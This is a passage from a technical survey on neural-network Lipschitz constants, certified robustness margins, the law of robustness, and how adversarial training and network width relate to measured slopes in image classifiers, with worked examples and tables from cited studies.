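The certificate requires a guaranteed upper bound on L, because an underestimate invalidates the certified radii, whereas an overestimate only shrinks them. One standard algorithm for computing the largest singular value of a weight matrix approaches it from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radii too large. Brau and colleagues also report that flaws in one published certifier led it to certify 98.42% of the MNIST test set at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, for a network that attackers could fool within that radius.

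Neither a small L nor a large margin is enough to make a network robust. A constant function has L = 0, as Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, but it cannot tell any classes apart. Brau and colleagues followed the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56, a convolutional network with 56 layers, as they moved away from a CIFAR-10 image. The margin started at 10.2 and reached zero at a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image, more than three times as far, although its margin was only 0.34, thirty times smaller. Ordinary training does not correct this, because minimising cross-entropy increases the difference between scores without taking into account how far the image is from the boundary.

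### The same argument for squared error

For a network with a single output, a perturbation within ρ moves the output by at most Lρ. The error on one example can therefore grow from |f(x) − y| to at most |f(x) − y| + Lρ. Squaring this and averaging over new examples gives

robust risk ≤ R + 2Lρ · E|f(x) − y| + L²ρ² ≤ (√R + Lρ)²

where "risk" is the expected squared error and R is its value without an attacker. The last step holds because the average of |f(x) − y| is never larger than √R.

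If R = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the robust risk is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. With L = 10 the bound rises to 1.44, which is uninformative for labels of +1 and −1 because a network that always outputs 0 has a robust risk of 1. The bound is nearly exact only if the network errs by about the same amount on every example and has a slope of about L around all of them.

### From clean training error to robust generalisation error

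R is an expectation over new examples, and training provides only the average over old ones. Bubeck and Sellke's limit on the difference between the two closes this gap. They state it for bounded losses that change no faster than the network's output. With outputs and labels between −1 and 1, squared error changes up to four times as fast, which multiplies the limit by four. Write R̂ for the clean training error, and consider networks with p parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most L. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, then with high probability all these networks obey

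robust generalisation error ≤ ( √(R̂ + G) + Lρ )², where G is of order 4 · max( L√(p/(nd)), 1/√n )

up to logarithms and constants. This inequality contains all three quantities, and it confirms that a low training error and a small Lipschitz constant together imply a low robust generalisation error when there are enough data.

For networks of realistic size, however, G is too large for the bound to be useful. With the CIFAR-10 figures used earlier (n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and p = 11 million, for inputs of length about 1), √(p/(nd)) is 0.27 and G is about 1.1 × L. A function that outputs both +1 and −1 on such inputs has L ≥ 1, so the bound is worse than the risk of a network that always outputs 0. At L = 1, G is 0.1 or less only if the network has at most about 96,000 parameters, and the omitted logarithms and constants would lower that limit further.

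The reason is closely related to the law of robustness. G is small only if L is well below √(nd/p), and by the law, a network in that range cannot fit noisy labels with training error far below the noise level. The combined bound is therefore useful for small networks, or networks with very small L, that have not memorised noise. It gives no information about large networks that have memorised it.

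Classification makes the problem worse. Take a single output f whose sign is the prediction, so that an input is safe when y·f(x) > Lρ. Replace the count of unsafe inputs with a ramp that equals 1 up to Lρ and falls in a straight line to 0 at 2Lρ. Applying the same theorem to the ramp gives

robust generalisation error ≤ share of training examples with y·f(x) < 2Lρ, plus a term of order (1/(Lρ)) · max( L√(p/(nd)), 1/√n )

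For large networks, the first entry of the maximum dominates, so L cancels and the extra term becomes √(p/(nd))/ρ. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, rescaling the image cube to diameter 1 reduces an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to 0.009. The extra term is then about 30, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, proved that the number of examples needed to learn a 1-Lipschitz classifier with a fixed margin does not depend on the size of the network. This is because if a function with Lipschitz constant L equals at least m on one input and at most −m on another, the two inputs are at least 2m/L apart, and only finitely many points that far apart fit into a bounded region. But the number that fit can grow exponentially with the dimension, so for photographs this guarantee may require an impractically large number of examples.

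In practice, researchers skip G and apply the margin certificate to a held-out test set. The only statistical uncertainty left comes from the test set being finite, as with any test error.

### Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and the constant of ReLU is 1. In ordinary networks, this product can be far above the network's actual constant L, which is hard to compute exactly. Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid this problem by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the product is exactly 1 and the bound is much tighter.

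Brau and colleagues distinguish the designs by how they enforce the constraint. Some add a penalty to the loss when a matrix departs from orthogonality, which keeps the constant only approximately at 1. Others compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters, or use an optimiser that keeps the matrix orthogonal at every step. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used such an optimiser and scaled their network to two billion parameters. The network replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features, and its activation takes the absolute value of some coordinates. Neither operation can increase the distance between two inputs.

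As well as constraining L, training has to produce large margins. A typical loss penalises any training example whose margin is below √2·L·ρ. Maximising the average margin instead does not work, because very large margins on some inputs can outweigh mistakes on many others. Béthune and colleagues proved that the 1-Lipschitz function with the largest average margin can have an error close to 50%, even on two classes that do not overlap.

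Transformers are harder to constrain because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) modified the attention layers and trained a language model with 145 million parameters. To match the accuracy of an unconstrained baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is far too large for a useful certificate. The largest activation they observed in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, so the network was operating nowhere near that worst case.

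Newhouse and colleagues also compared two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. Each had a clean accuracy of about 45%. They attacked both on 2,000 test images with ℓ2 perturbations of increasing size. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under larger perturbations. It was less confident on unperturbed images, but its confidence declined more slowly as the perturbations grew.

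The two networks had equal clean accuracy, which makes this comparison cleaner than most, and the result is in the direction the margin certificate suggests. But this is only one pair of networks, and they differed in optimiser as well as weight constraint. The two figures are products of layer norms, so they are upper bounds rather than measured constants. They are also stated in root-mean-square norms. For 3,072 inputs and 10 scores, they correspond to ordinary ℓ2 bounds of about 0.87 and 435.

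### Certified accuracy and adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, the 256-million-parameter network of Hu and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 85.0% when trained on the original images alone. Adding artificial images from a diffusion model and doubling the network's size improved every figure:

| ℓ2 radius (pixels from 0 to 1) | Certified accuracy, original images | Certified accuracy, with generated images |
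|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 85.0% | 92.7% |
| 36/255 ≈ 0.14 | 73.2% | 81.7% |
| 72/255 ≈ 0.28 | 58.8% | 68.6% |
| 108/255 ≈ 0.42 | 43.3% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their largest network reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A version trained for radius 1 had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy.

These radii are small compared with the usual ℓ∞ benchmark. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the table. The certified figures therefore cannot be compared with the 75.28% on RobustBench.

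In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) compared versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked all of them with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Some versions had a fixed bound L. In their method, LiST, the bound adjusts during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy, and an offset in the loss pushes the network towards larger margins.

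| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy, radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.95% | 0.28% | none |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 86.99% | 61.88% | none |
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| L = 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
| L = 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |
| LiST with offset 3 | 76.93% | 53.04% | 63.06% |

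Adversarial training, with no limit on L, beat the best constrained network by nearly nine percentage points under attack and by ten on clean images. The much larger network of Hu and colleagues still has lower certified accuracy than the adversarially trained network has under attack. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so at 0.5 it is at most the 55.8% that their network reaches at 0.42, even with generated images. The comparison slightly favours adversarial training, because the 55.8% is guaranteed, while a stronger attack could still lower the adversarially trained network's 61.88%. On current evidence, a user who wants a proof of robustness must still accept somewhat lower measured robustness.

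The table also shows that the certificate can be very loose. At L = 128, only 0.77% of test images are certified at radius 0.14, yet 32.76% withstand AutoAttack at a radius more than three times as large. The certificate is correct, but it covers almost none of the robustness the network appears to have.

Robust accuracy does not improve steadily as L falls, either. It is higher at L = 4 than at L = 1, because a network constrained to L = 1 cannot fit the classes well enough. It also varies widely among networks with the same L. Among the earlier CIFAR-10 designs with L = 1 that Hu and colleagues list, certified accuracy at radius 108/255 ranges from 32.1% to 49.0%. When they enlarged their own network from 64 to 256 million parameters without extra data, its clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but its certified accuracy at that radius fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Both networks had L =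 1, so the decline came entirely from smaller margins on test images. Hu and colleagues attribute it to overfitting on a small data set, and adding generated images helped. Brau and colleagues cite one measurement in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Zero robust error with any large Lipschitz constant

Now consider the reverse inference, from a small robust error to a small L. A one-dimensional example is enough to refute it. Let the inputs be uniformly distributed on 0.2 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, let the label be the sign of x, and let the attacker move x by at most ρ = 0.1. The model is a straight line through the origin, cut off at −1 and 1:

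f(x) = kx, clipped to [−1, 1]

Its Lipschitz constant is k. The attacker's best move is towards zero, which brings the input to a distance of |x| − 0.1 from the origin, and this is never less than 0.1. If k = 10, the output there is ±1, so the robust loss is zero. The same is true for any larger k, such as 1,000.

With k = 5, the line reaches ±1 only at a distance of 0.2. The model still fits all unperturbed inputs exactly, but the attacker can do some damage where |x| is between 0.2 and 0.3. Writing u = |x| − 0.1 for the distance after the attack, the average robust loss is

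(1/0.8) · ∫ (1 − 5u)² du from 0.1 to 0.2 = (1/0.8) · (0.125/15) ≈ 0.010

| Slope k = L | Clean squared loss | Robust squared loss | Upper bound (√R + Lρ)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

The model with the smallest Lipschitz constant has the largest robust loss. The upper bound is correct in all three rows, but it ranks the models in the wrong order. At k = 1,000, the margin certificate guarantees a radius of only |f(x)|/L = 0.001 everywhere, although no input is closer than 0.2 to the decision boundary.

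Robustness even requires a larger L here. The classes are 0.4 apart, so a function that fits the clean labels exactly must rise by 2 over that distance, which requires L ≥ 5. If the function must also equal ±1 everywhere the attacker can reach, it has only 0.2 in which to rise, so L must be at least 10. In general, if inputs with labels +1 and −1 lie a distance D apart, zero robust loss requires L ≥ 2/(D − 2ρ). This is a lower bound on L, whereas Bubeck and Sellke's comparison would need an upper bound.

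### Rescaling the scores

A classifier's Lipschitz constant L does not determine its robust test error, because dividing all the network's scores by a constant divides L by the same constant and changes no prediction. Béthune and colleagues point out that any network with a finite Lipschitz constant can therefore be rescaled to L = 1 without changing its accuracy or robust test error. In the comparison by Newhouse and colleagues, dividing the steeper network's scores by about 501 would lower its Lipschitz bound to 15.2, the same as the other network's, but make it no more robust.

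Béthune and colleagues trained a network with L = 1 on the 100-class data set CIFAR-100 after assigning the labels at random. It reached a training accuracy of 99.96%, which shows how little L = 1 restricts a classifier. This does not contradict the law of robustness, because the law concerns squared error. A network needs outputs of a certain size to reproduce labels of +1 and −1, but it can pick the right class by scoring it only slightly higher than the others. The MNIST experiments counted misclassified digits, so their results do not set a scale for measuring L.

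The certificate is a lower bound on an input's distance to the decision boundary, and it depends only on the ratio of the margin to L, which rescaling does not change. Robust test error depends on the distance itself. A robust error of 5% at radius ρ means that 95% of inputs are correctly classified and lie more than ρ from the boundary.

For two classes, this does imply the existence of a gentle function, though not that the network itself is gentle. Let s(x) be the distance from x to the decision boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. Moving x by some amount changes s by no more than that amount, so s has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Now define

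g(x) = s(x)/ρ, clipped to [−1, 1]

The function g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ρ and makes the same predictions as the original classifier. Wherever the classifier is robustly correct, g equals the label. Elsewhere the squared error of g is at most 4, so its clean risk is at most four times the robust error rate. In the one-dimensional example, the boundary is at zero and g is the line with slope 10 for every k.

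Bubeck and Sellke's theorem does not apply directly to g, however, because it requires outputs that change gradually with the parameters. A small change in the weights may create a new patch of boundary right next to x, which changes g(x) abruptly. A law based on the distance to the boundary therefore needs its own proof.

### Steep regions away from the data

With squared error, k = 1,000 still does as well as k = 10 because the line with slope 1,000 is steep only between −0.001 and 0.001. No inputs lie in that interval, and the attacker cannot move any input closer to zero than 0.1. Rescaling no longer explains the result, because squared error fixes the scale of the output.

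Real image classes may have such gaps between them. Béthune and colleagues cite studies in which the classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 are separated, and a network's slopes could be steepest between those classes.

The certificate for x only involves points near x, so it can use a local Lipschitz constant, as long as the certified radius stays inside the region where that constant applies. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports that, for one network with a simple global bound of 236.4, local bounds increased the average certified radius by a factor of 6.14. This is consistent with the network's output changing more slowly near its inputs than elsewhere, but a tighter method of calculation may account for part of the difference.

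A small robust loss limits how much the output varies near the data. Suppose the robust squared loss at x is r. Then the output at every point within radius ρ of x is within √r of the label, so no two of these outputs differ by more than 2√r. This holds whatever the network's global Lipschitz constant.

Even so, it limits the total change, not the slope. Adding the ripple 0.01 · sin(1,000,000x) to the line with k = 10 changes the output by at most 0.01 and raises the robust loss to at most 0.0001. But the ripple's slope reaches 10,000, both near the inputs and elsewhere. A low robust loss therefore does not imply a small local Lipschitz constant either. Ruling out ripples would require measuring slopes directly or considering changes over a minimum distance.

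### An average cannot bound a maximum

A robust test can also miss a steep region that contains inputs, if they are rare. Suppose a network's slope is small except in a region that contains one input in 100,000. A test set of 10,000 images has about a 10% chance of including an input from that region. If it includes one, that input raises the robust test error by at most 0.01 percentage points. Both figures are the same whether the slope in that region is a thousand or a billion.

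A statement about most inputs survives. Let V(x) be the largest difference between two outputs within radius ρ of x. Since V(x)² is at most 4r at each input, its average is at most four times the robust risk. By Markov's inequality,

share of inputs with V(x) ≥ t ≤ 4 · (robust risk) / t²

If the robust risk is 0.01, the output varies by 0.5 or more around at most 16% of inputs, and if the risk is 0.0001, around at most 0.16%. This calculation is unnecessary for classifiers because their robust error rate is already a share of inputs.

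If the robust risk is exactly zero and the network is continuous, the network is robustly correct at every input the distribution can produce, because a continuous network that failed at one such input would also fail on a small region around it. Networks trained on photographs are far from zero robust risk. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench still fails on at least 24.72% of test images, and its score does not limit how steep the network can be around those images.

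## Measuring Lipschitz constants in trained networks

A network with low robust test error may still have a very large Lipschitz constant, so researchers have to estimate the constant separately rather than infer it from a robustness benchmark. For most networks they can only find upper and lower bounds, which can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude in deep image classifiers.

### Why exact computation is hard

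A network of linear layers and ReLU units is piecewise linear. Each hidden unit is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0, and the output is a linear function of the input as long as no unit switches. For a two-layer network f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x), the slope within one piece is the matrix W₂ · diag(s) · W₁, where s contains a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest norm of this matrix over all patterns s that some input produces. With 200 hidden units there can be 2²⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁶⁰.

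Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding the worst pattern is NP-hard even with two layers. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Their proof hides a known hard problem in the weights. Take a single output and set all the output weights to 1. The squared slope is then

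‖W₁ᵀs‖² = sᵀHs, with H = W₁W₁ᵀ.

If H has full rank, every pattern occurs for some input. Computing L then means maximising sᵀHs over all corners of a cube, which is NP-hard in the worst case but may be easier for particular networks.

### Upper bounds from the weights

The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' norms. Consider a toy network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(3x₁) + 3 · ReLU(x₂)

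The first layer multiplies x₁ by 3 and x₂ by 1, so its norm is 3. The second layer has weights 1 and 3 and a norm of √10 ≈ 3.16. The product is 9.49. To find the true constant, we can go through the four patterns:

| Units that are on | Gradient of f | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (3, 3) | 4.24 |
| First only | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Second only | (0, 3) | 3 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

L is therefore 4.24, and the product bound is more than twice as large. The first layer stretches x₁ most, but the second layer responds most strongly to the unit that receives x₂, so no input direction gets the maximum stretch from both layers.

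This error multiplies with depth. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised case in which each layer stretches one direction much more than all others, and these directions are random. Each layer of activations then makes the product bound too large by a factor of about π. With five linear layers and four layers of activations between them, the excess is π⁴ ≈ 97. Their algorithm SeqLip recovers part of it by looking for the worst activation pattern between each pair of neighbouring layers. They tried it on fully connected networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, where a fine grid search comes close to the true constant:

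| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Largest gradient on a grid | Largest gradient on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 10.0 |

At ten layers, the product is over a thousand times too large, and SeqLip is still 144 times too large. For AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, the product was 3.62 × 10⁷, and an approximate version of SeqLip gave 5.45 × 10⁶.

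Semidefinite methods get much closer by considering all the layers together. They use the fact that a ReLU unit's output never changes by more than its input, and never in the opposite direction. If the unit's input changes by Δv and its output by Δh, then

Δh · (Δv − Δh) ≥ 0.

The method LipSDP looks for the smallest L for which L²‖Δx‖² − (Δf)² is a sum of such terms, with nonnegative weights, and of squares. In the toy network this works with L² = 18:

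18‖Δx‖² − (Δf)² = 4Δh₁(3Δx₁ − Δh₁) + 36Δh₂(Δx₂ − Δh₂) + 18(Δx₁ − Δh₁/3)² + 18(Δx₂ − Δh₂)² + (Δh₁ − 3Δh₂)²

No term on the right can be negative, so |Δf| ≤ √18 · ‖Δx‖ for every pair of inputs. The bound is exact here, because √18 ≈ 4.24 is the network's Lipschitz constant. In larger networks the bound is usually not exact, because the inequalities also allow combinations of slopes that no input produces.

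LipSDP has to satisfy one matrix inequality that covers the whole network, and the cost of doing so rises steeply with depth. A method called ECLipsE replaces this inequality with a chain of small problems. It starts with M₀ = I, the identity matrix. For each hidden layer i, it chooses a diagonal matrix Λᵢ of nonnegative weights and computes

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ.

It picks the weights that make Mᵢ as large as possible in the directions the next layer responds to. After processing the last hidden layer, it bounds L² by the largest eigenvalue of W_N M_{N−1}⁻¹ W_Nᵀ, where N is the number of linear layers. In the toy network, M₁ has diagonal entries 1/9 and 1, which again gives L² ≤ 9 + 9 = 18. Running time grows only linearly with depth, but choosing the weights one layer at a time makes the bounds somewhat looser than LipSDP's.

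*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* adapts this chain to a ball around one input. It first bounds how much each unit's input can vary within the ball. A ReLU unit that stays on, or off, throughout the ball has a known slope, so the method can treat it as linear. For a random network with 30 layers of 128 units, the product of norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient at the centre of the ball had a norm of 0.0015. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3,125, the local bound fell by many orders of magnitude and approached the gradient norm.

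### Lower bounds from sampled inputs

The norm of the gradient at any one input is a lower bound on L, and so is the largest norm over a sample. In the toy network, the gradient norms at (1, −1), (−1, 2) and (−2, −1) are 3, 3 and 0, so the estimate is 3. This is too low because none of the three inputs turns on both units. Adding the input (1, 1) would give the exact value. We could also estimate L by dividing the difference between two outputs by the distance between their inputs. Among the original three inputs, the largest such ratio is only 1.90.

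| Estimate for the toy network | Value |
|---|---|
| Product of norms | 9.49 |
| Semidefinite bound | 4.24 |
| True constant | 4.24 |
| Largest gradient at three inputs | 3.00 |
| Largest ratio between three inputs | 1.90 |

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, used the largest gradient norm on the training set as their main lower bound. For networks with several outputs, they used the norm of the matrix of all the gradients. In one small network this bound was 19.4, while the largest ratio of output change to input change between pairs of points was 8.8. To check how close the bound is to the true Lipschitz constant, they trained a network on 45 points in the plane from three overlapping classes. The largest gradient norm was 135.8 on the training points and 144.2 on a grid of a million points, and the product bound was 389.1.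 The function was steepest near the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points.

No grid can cover an image classifier's input space finely enough, so Khromov and Singh looked for larger gradients at test images, mixtures of two images, adversarial examples and noisy inputs. Their estimates of the Lipschitz constant changed little. For ResNet-18, for instance, mixing pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest gradients less than doubled the typical gradient norm. By contrast, the product bound for ResNet-50 exceeded the lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product bound was around 10²⁷ even before training.

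Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound is much closer than the product to the steepest slope near the data. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish the global constant, because all these searches started from real images or modest changes to them. A search can underestimate the constant even in two dimensions, far fewer than the 150,528 of an ImageNet input. In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, the data points gave 10.0 and simulated annealing, a randomised search, gave 5.8, while the grid search gave 17.1.

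### Training, width and label noise

Both bounds grow during training. Khromov and Singh tracked them in two networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a version of MNIST with only 40 numbers per example. With 256 hidden units, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. So even in a very wide network, the random initial weights are a poor guide to the Lipschitz constant after training.

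Width has a less regular effect. These are the largest gradient norms on the training set for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with one random seed each:

| Channels in the first layer | Parameters | Largest gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 |

The peak occurs where the number of parameters is close to the number of training examples, 50,000. A network of about that size is just able to fit all its training labels. Test error often peaks there too and then falls in larger networks, a pattern known as double descent. On CIFAR-100, Khromov and Singh found the same rise and fall in the lower bound, the product bound and the average gradient norm.

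Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, observed this pattern in convolutional networks and ResNets with up to 20% of the training labels randomised. They measured the root mean square of the gradient norm over the training set. Both this measure and the product of norms peaked near the width at which the network first fitted every label. Networks near that width needed long training to fit the last labels, and their gradients grew throughout. Much wider networks fitted the labels quickly, after which their gradients almost stopped growing.

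Gamba and colleagues trace part of the effect to a link between weights and inputs. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the first layer's result, W₁x. The gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀg, whose norm is at most ‖W₁‖ · ‖g‖. The gradient with respect to the weights W₁ has norm ‖g‖ · ‖x‖. Combining the two gives

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W₁ f‖.

If ‖W₁‖ is moderate and small changes to the weights hardly affect the output at a training example, then small changes to the input hardly affect it either. Consistent with this, the curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights peaked near the same width.

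A root mean square never exceeds the maximum, so it is a lower bound on L. But it can be far below L and cannot replace L in the law of robustness, which does not hold for average slopes.

Khromov and Singh's experiment with label noise comes closer to testing the law. They shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained networks of many widths. At a given width, the largest gradient first rose with the share of shuffled labels, then fell once there were too many for the network to fit. A network that cannot memorise random labels does best with a nearly constant output, which has almost no slope. Wider networks could fit more shuffled labels before the gradient fell, and the widest fitted random labels with smaller gradients than networks of moderate width. The initial rise with label noise and the smaller gradients in the widest networks are both in the direction the law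 suggests. However, the networks minimised cross-entropy, which does not fix the scale of the scores, and the measurements are lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant.

### Slope and robustness without adversarial training

Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, measured slope and robustness in the same networks. They widened three architectures in ten steps each: a fully connected and a convolutional network on MNIST, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They attacked every network with PGD and AutoAttack on 1,000 test images, then checked for six known signs of a failed attack and found none. In all three families, larger networks were more robust to the attacks.

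The product bound did not decrease meaningfully with size. To estimate a lower bound, Gupta and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each test image 100 times and took the largest gradient of any difference between two scores, since a margin certificate depends on that slope. Lower values went with higher robust accuracy for the fully connected network and the ResNet, but not for the convolutional network.

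None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the results do not show whether size has the same effect in networks that are. Gupta and colleagues also kept the version of each network with the best validation accuracy. The law depends on training error, which may not be lowest in that version.

### Adversarially trained networks

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, began by asking whether image data allow a classifier that is accurate, robust and gentle at once. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class:

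| Data set | Usual perturbation radius | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In every case the distance is more than twice the radius, so an attacker limited to that radius cannot make an image of one class equally close to another class. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

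Suppose any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. Give each class i the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible input of class i) / r

and predict the class with the lowest score. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. For an input of class y, the score f_y is 0 and all the others are at least 2. A perturbation of length r raises f_y to at most 1 and lowers the others to no less than 1. Within any smaller radius, class y keeps the lowest score, so the classifier has zero robust error. If the CIFAR-10 distances held for every possible image, r would be 0.106 and 1/r about 9.4.

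Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on such data. They prove that a suitable function exists, but building it requires knowing every possible input in each class, and training provides only a sample. They also assume that each input has one correct label, so the noise level σ² is zero and the law of robustness does not apply.

They then compared training methods. For each test image they searched within the perturbation radius for the point that maximised the change in the outputs, in the ℓ1 norm, divided by the ℓ∞ length of the perturbation. They averaged the result over the test set. TRADES, one of the methods, adds a penalty for changes in the output within the radius, with a weight β. Robust self-training combines clean and robust losses, with a weight λ on the robust one. The robust accuracies for CIFAR-10 come from PGD with 10 steps,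 and adding the published gaps to the test figures gives the training column:

| Training method | Average local constant | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 425.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Locally linear regularisation | 94.7 | 26.6% | 22.1% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 25.3% | 21.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 88.3% | 43.7% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 93.5% | 43.5% |
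| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 23.8 | 85.3% | 41.8% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 23.2 | 82.2% | 40.9% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.4 | 94.3% | 46.6% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 20.7 | 75.8% | 39.6% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 91.2% | 48.6% |

Across the whole table, the more robust methods mostly have smaller local constants, as Yang and colleagues observe, but this pattern comes largely from the contrast between the first three methods and the rest. Among the seven networks trained against perturbations, the rank correlation between local constant and robust test accuracy is only −0.11, where 1 means the two orderings agree and −1 means they are opposite. In robust self-training, a larger λ raised both the local constant and the robust accuracy.

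Robust training accuracy predicts the order of robust test accuracy much better than the local Lipschitz constant does, with a rank correlation of 0.82 among the same seven networks. It also explains why gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 have robust test accuracies of 21.3% and 43.7% despite having almost the same local constant. The gradient-regularised network never learned to withstand attacks on its training images. On Restricted ImageNet, the rank correlations for these seven methods are −0.39 for the local constant and 0.93 for robust training accuracy. These are small samples from one study, but they suggest that the local constant is a poor guide to robustness unless training error is also considered.

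Too much smoothness can also make a network underfit. On MNIST, the smaller of two convolutional networks had a local Lipschitz constant of 8.8 and a robust accuracy of 97.2% after adversarial training. TRADES with β = 6 lowered the constant to 2.9, but robust accuracy dropped to 93.7%, and clean training accuracy was only 97.5%.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, cut the robust generalisation gap of adversarial training on SVHN from 25.7 to 6.5 percentage points. It also lowered the local Lipschitz constant from 16.5 to 11.7 and raised robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, dropout cut the gap from 49.9 to 44.1 points, but the constant rose from 26.2 to 31.6 and robust accuracy hardly changed.

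Guaranteed local bounds show a similar contrast between standard and robust networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* reports them for two MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 128 units, around 20 random images and at eight radii from 1/256 to 1/2. At every radius, the more robust network had the smaller average bound and failed less often under PGD. However, that network was trained with Jacobian regularisation rather than adversarial training. Jacobian regularisation is meant to make local constants small by directly penalising the gradient of the outputs, so this comparison cannot show whether adversarial training would have the same effect.

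### Predicting the robust generalisation gap

Some researchers have looked for a measurable property of a network that predicts its robust generalisation gap. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues ran a large-scale comparison of measures based on margins, smoothness and flatness (how little the loss changes when the weights change). *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) cites their results and those of Yang and colleagues as evidence that margin and smoothness measures often have a strong negative correlation with the gap. It infers that beyond some point, larger margins and smoother functions may harm robust generalisation.

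Across the ten networks in the CIFAR-10 table, the rank correlation between the local Lipschitz constant and the gap between training and test error under attack is −0.45, so networks with larger constants tend to have smaller gaps. But the network with the largest constant has a gap of zero only because it fails under attack on every training and test image, so this correlation is no reason to prefer networks with larger constants.

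*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) measured how much the robust loss rises under random weight changes and under worst-case small ones. More robust networks generally had flatter losses, and most methods that improved robustness also improved flatness. The inequality of Gamba and colleagues suggests one reason, since a network that is insensitive to changes in its first-layer weights is also insensitive to changes in its inputs. However, the inequality applies only at the training inputs, not at every point an attacker can reach.

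Correlations of this kind may depend on details of the training set-up. *Position* (2025), which covers ordinary rather than robust generalisation, warns that many proposed measures are fragile, meaning that they can change greatly after modest changes in training that barely affect test performance. It recommends checking each measure for this fragility before treating it as an explanation.

### Which estimates could test the law

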